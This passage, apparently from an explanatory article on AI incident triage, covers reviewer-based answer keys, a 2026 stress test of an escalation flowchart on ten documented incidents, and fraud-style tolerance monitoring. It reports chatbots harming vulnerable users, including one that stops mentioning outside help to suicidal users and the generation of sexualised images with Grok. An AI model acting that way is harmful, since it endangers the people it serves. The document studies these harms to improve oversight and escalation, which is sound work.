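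If two reviewers disagree about whether last month's chatbot behaved differently, showing both of them the logs should settle it. Other disagreements persist however much evidence the reviewers share, as they did among the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies. If two informed reviewers still disagree about how often a chatbot should press a suicidal user to seek help, that is good evidence that the concern involves a value choice, regardless of how either of them labeled it.

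A developer can use this distinction to build an answer key. Several people from different backgrounds label each test case separately, then discuss the evidence and label it again. The developer can use the cases they now agree on to measure the screeners' accuracy. It puts the rest in a separate category and checks whether the screeners referred them. This method doesn't produce a single accuracy figure, but it avoids penalising screeners for disagreeing with a manager.

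### Testing the rules on known incidents

A company can also test its written rules before anyone uses them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this for rules about which AI incidents need an international response. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, and arranged them as a flowchart. Early steps cover whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident belongs to a pattern. Later steps cover how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether the incident was a near miss.

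They then applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents, asking whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as how many countries were affected or what data the developer had, to see when the answer would change. The flowchart led to escalation for five incidents, an alert for two and no action for three.

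The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as a state-backed cyberattack, and less well on harm that builds up gradually. Around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single conversation would have met the threshold. The case qualified for escalation only because one criterion let the assessors group related incidents and judge them together. The same was true of the sexualised images made with Grok.

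Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity test, although neither reached the required level in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Passing therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other people might decide differently and that ten incidents are too few to cover every kind of risk. They also wrote the criteria they were testing and had no independent list of correct answers.

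One of the incidents with no action shows a problem with copying the flowchart inside a company. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The case was discarded under the flowchart's criteria because AI had not caused the attack. That may be reasonable for international coordination, but a developer's own triage needs to catch value choices such as whether to warn the police.

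Gomez and colleagues suggest treating harms that never stop the way banks treat fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could record how often its chatbot stops mentioning outside help and escalate when the rate rises unusually fast. This would catch a new fault, but it could make a bad situation look normal if the rate was too high from the start.

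A developer could run the same kind of exercise on its triage rules in an afternoon. It might start with the report of a chatbot that stops mentioning help after a suicidal user declines it, note where the report goes under the rules, and then change one fact at a time. The user could be 14, there could be 40 such reports instead of one, or the chatbot could be working exactly as its designers intended. If the last change means the concern no longer goes to the ethics reviewer, the rule responsible needs rewriting.
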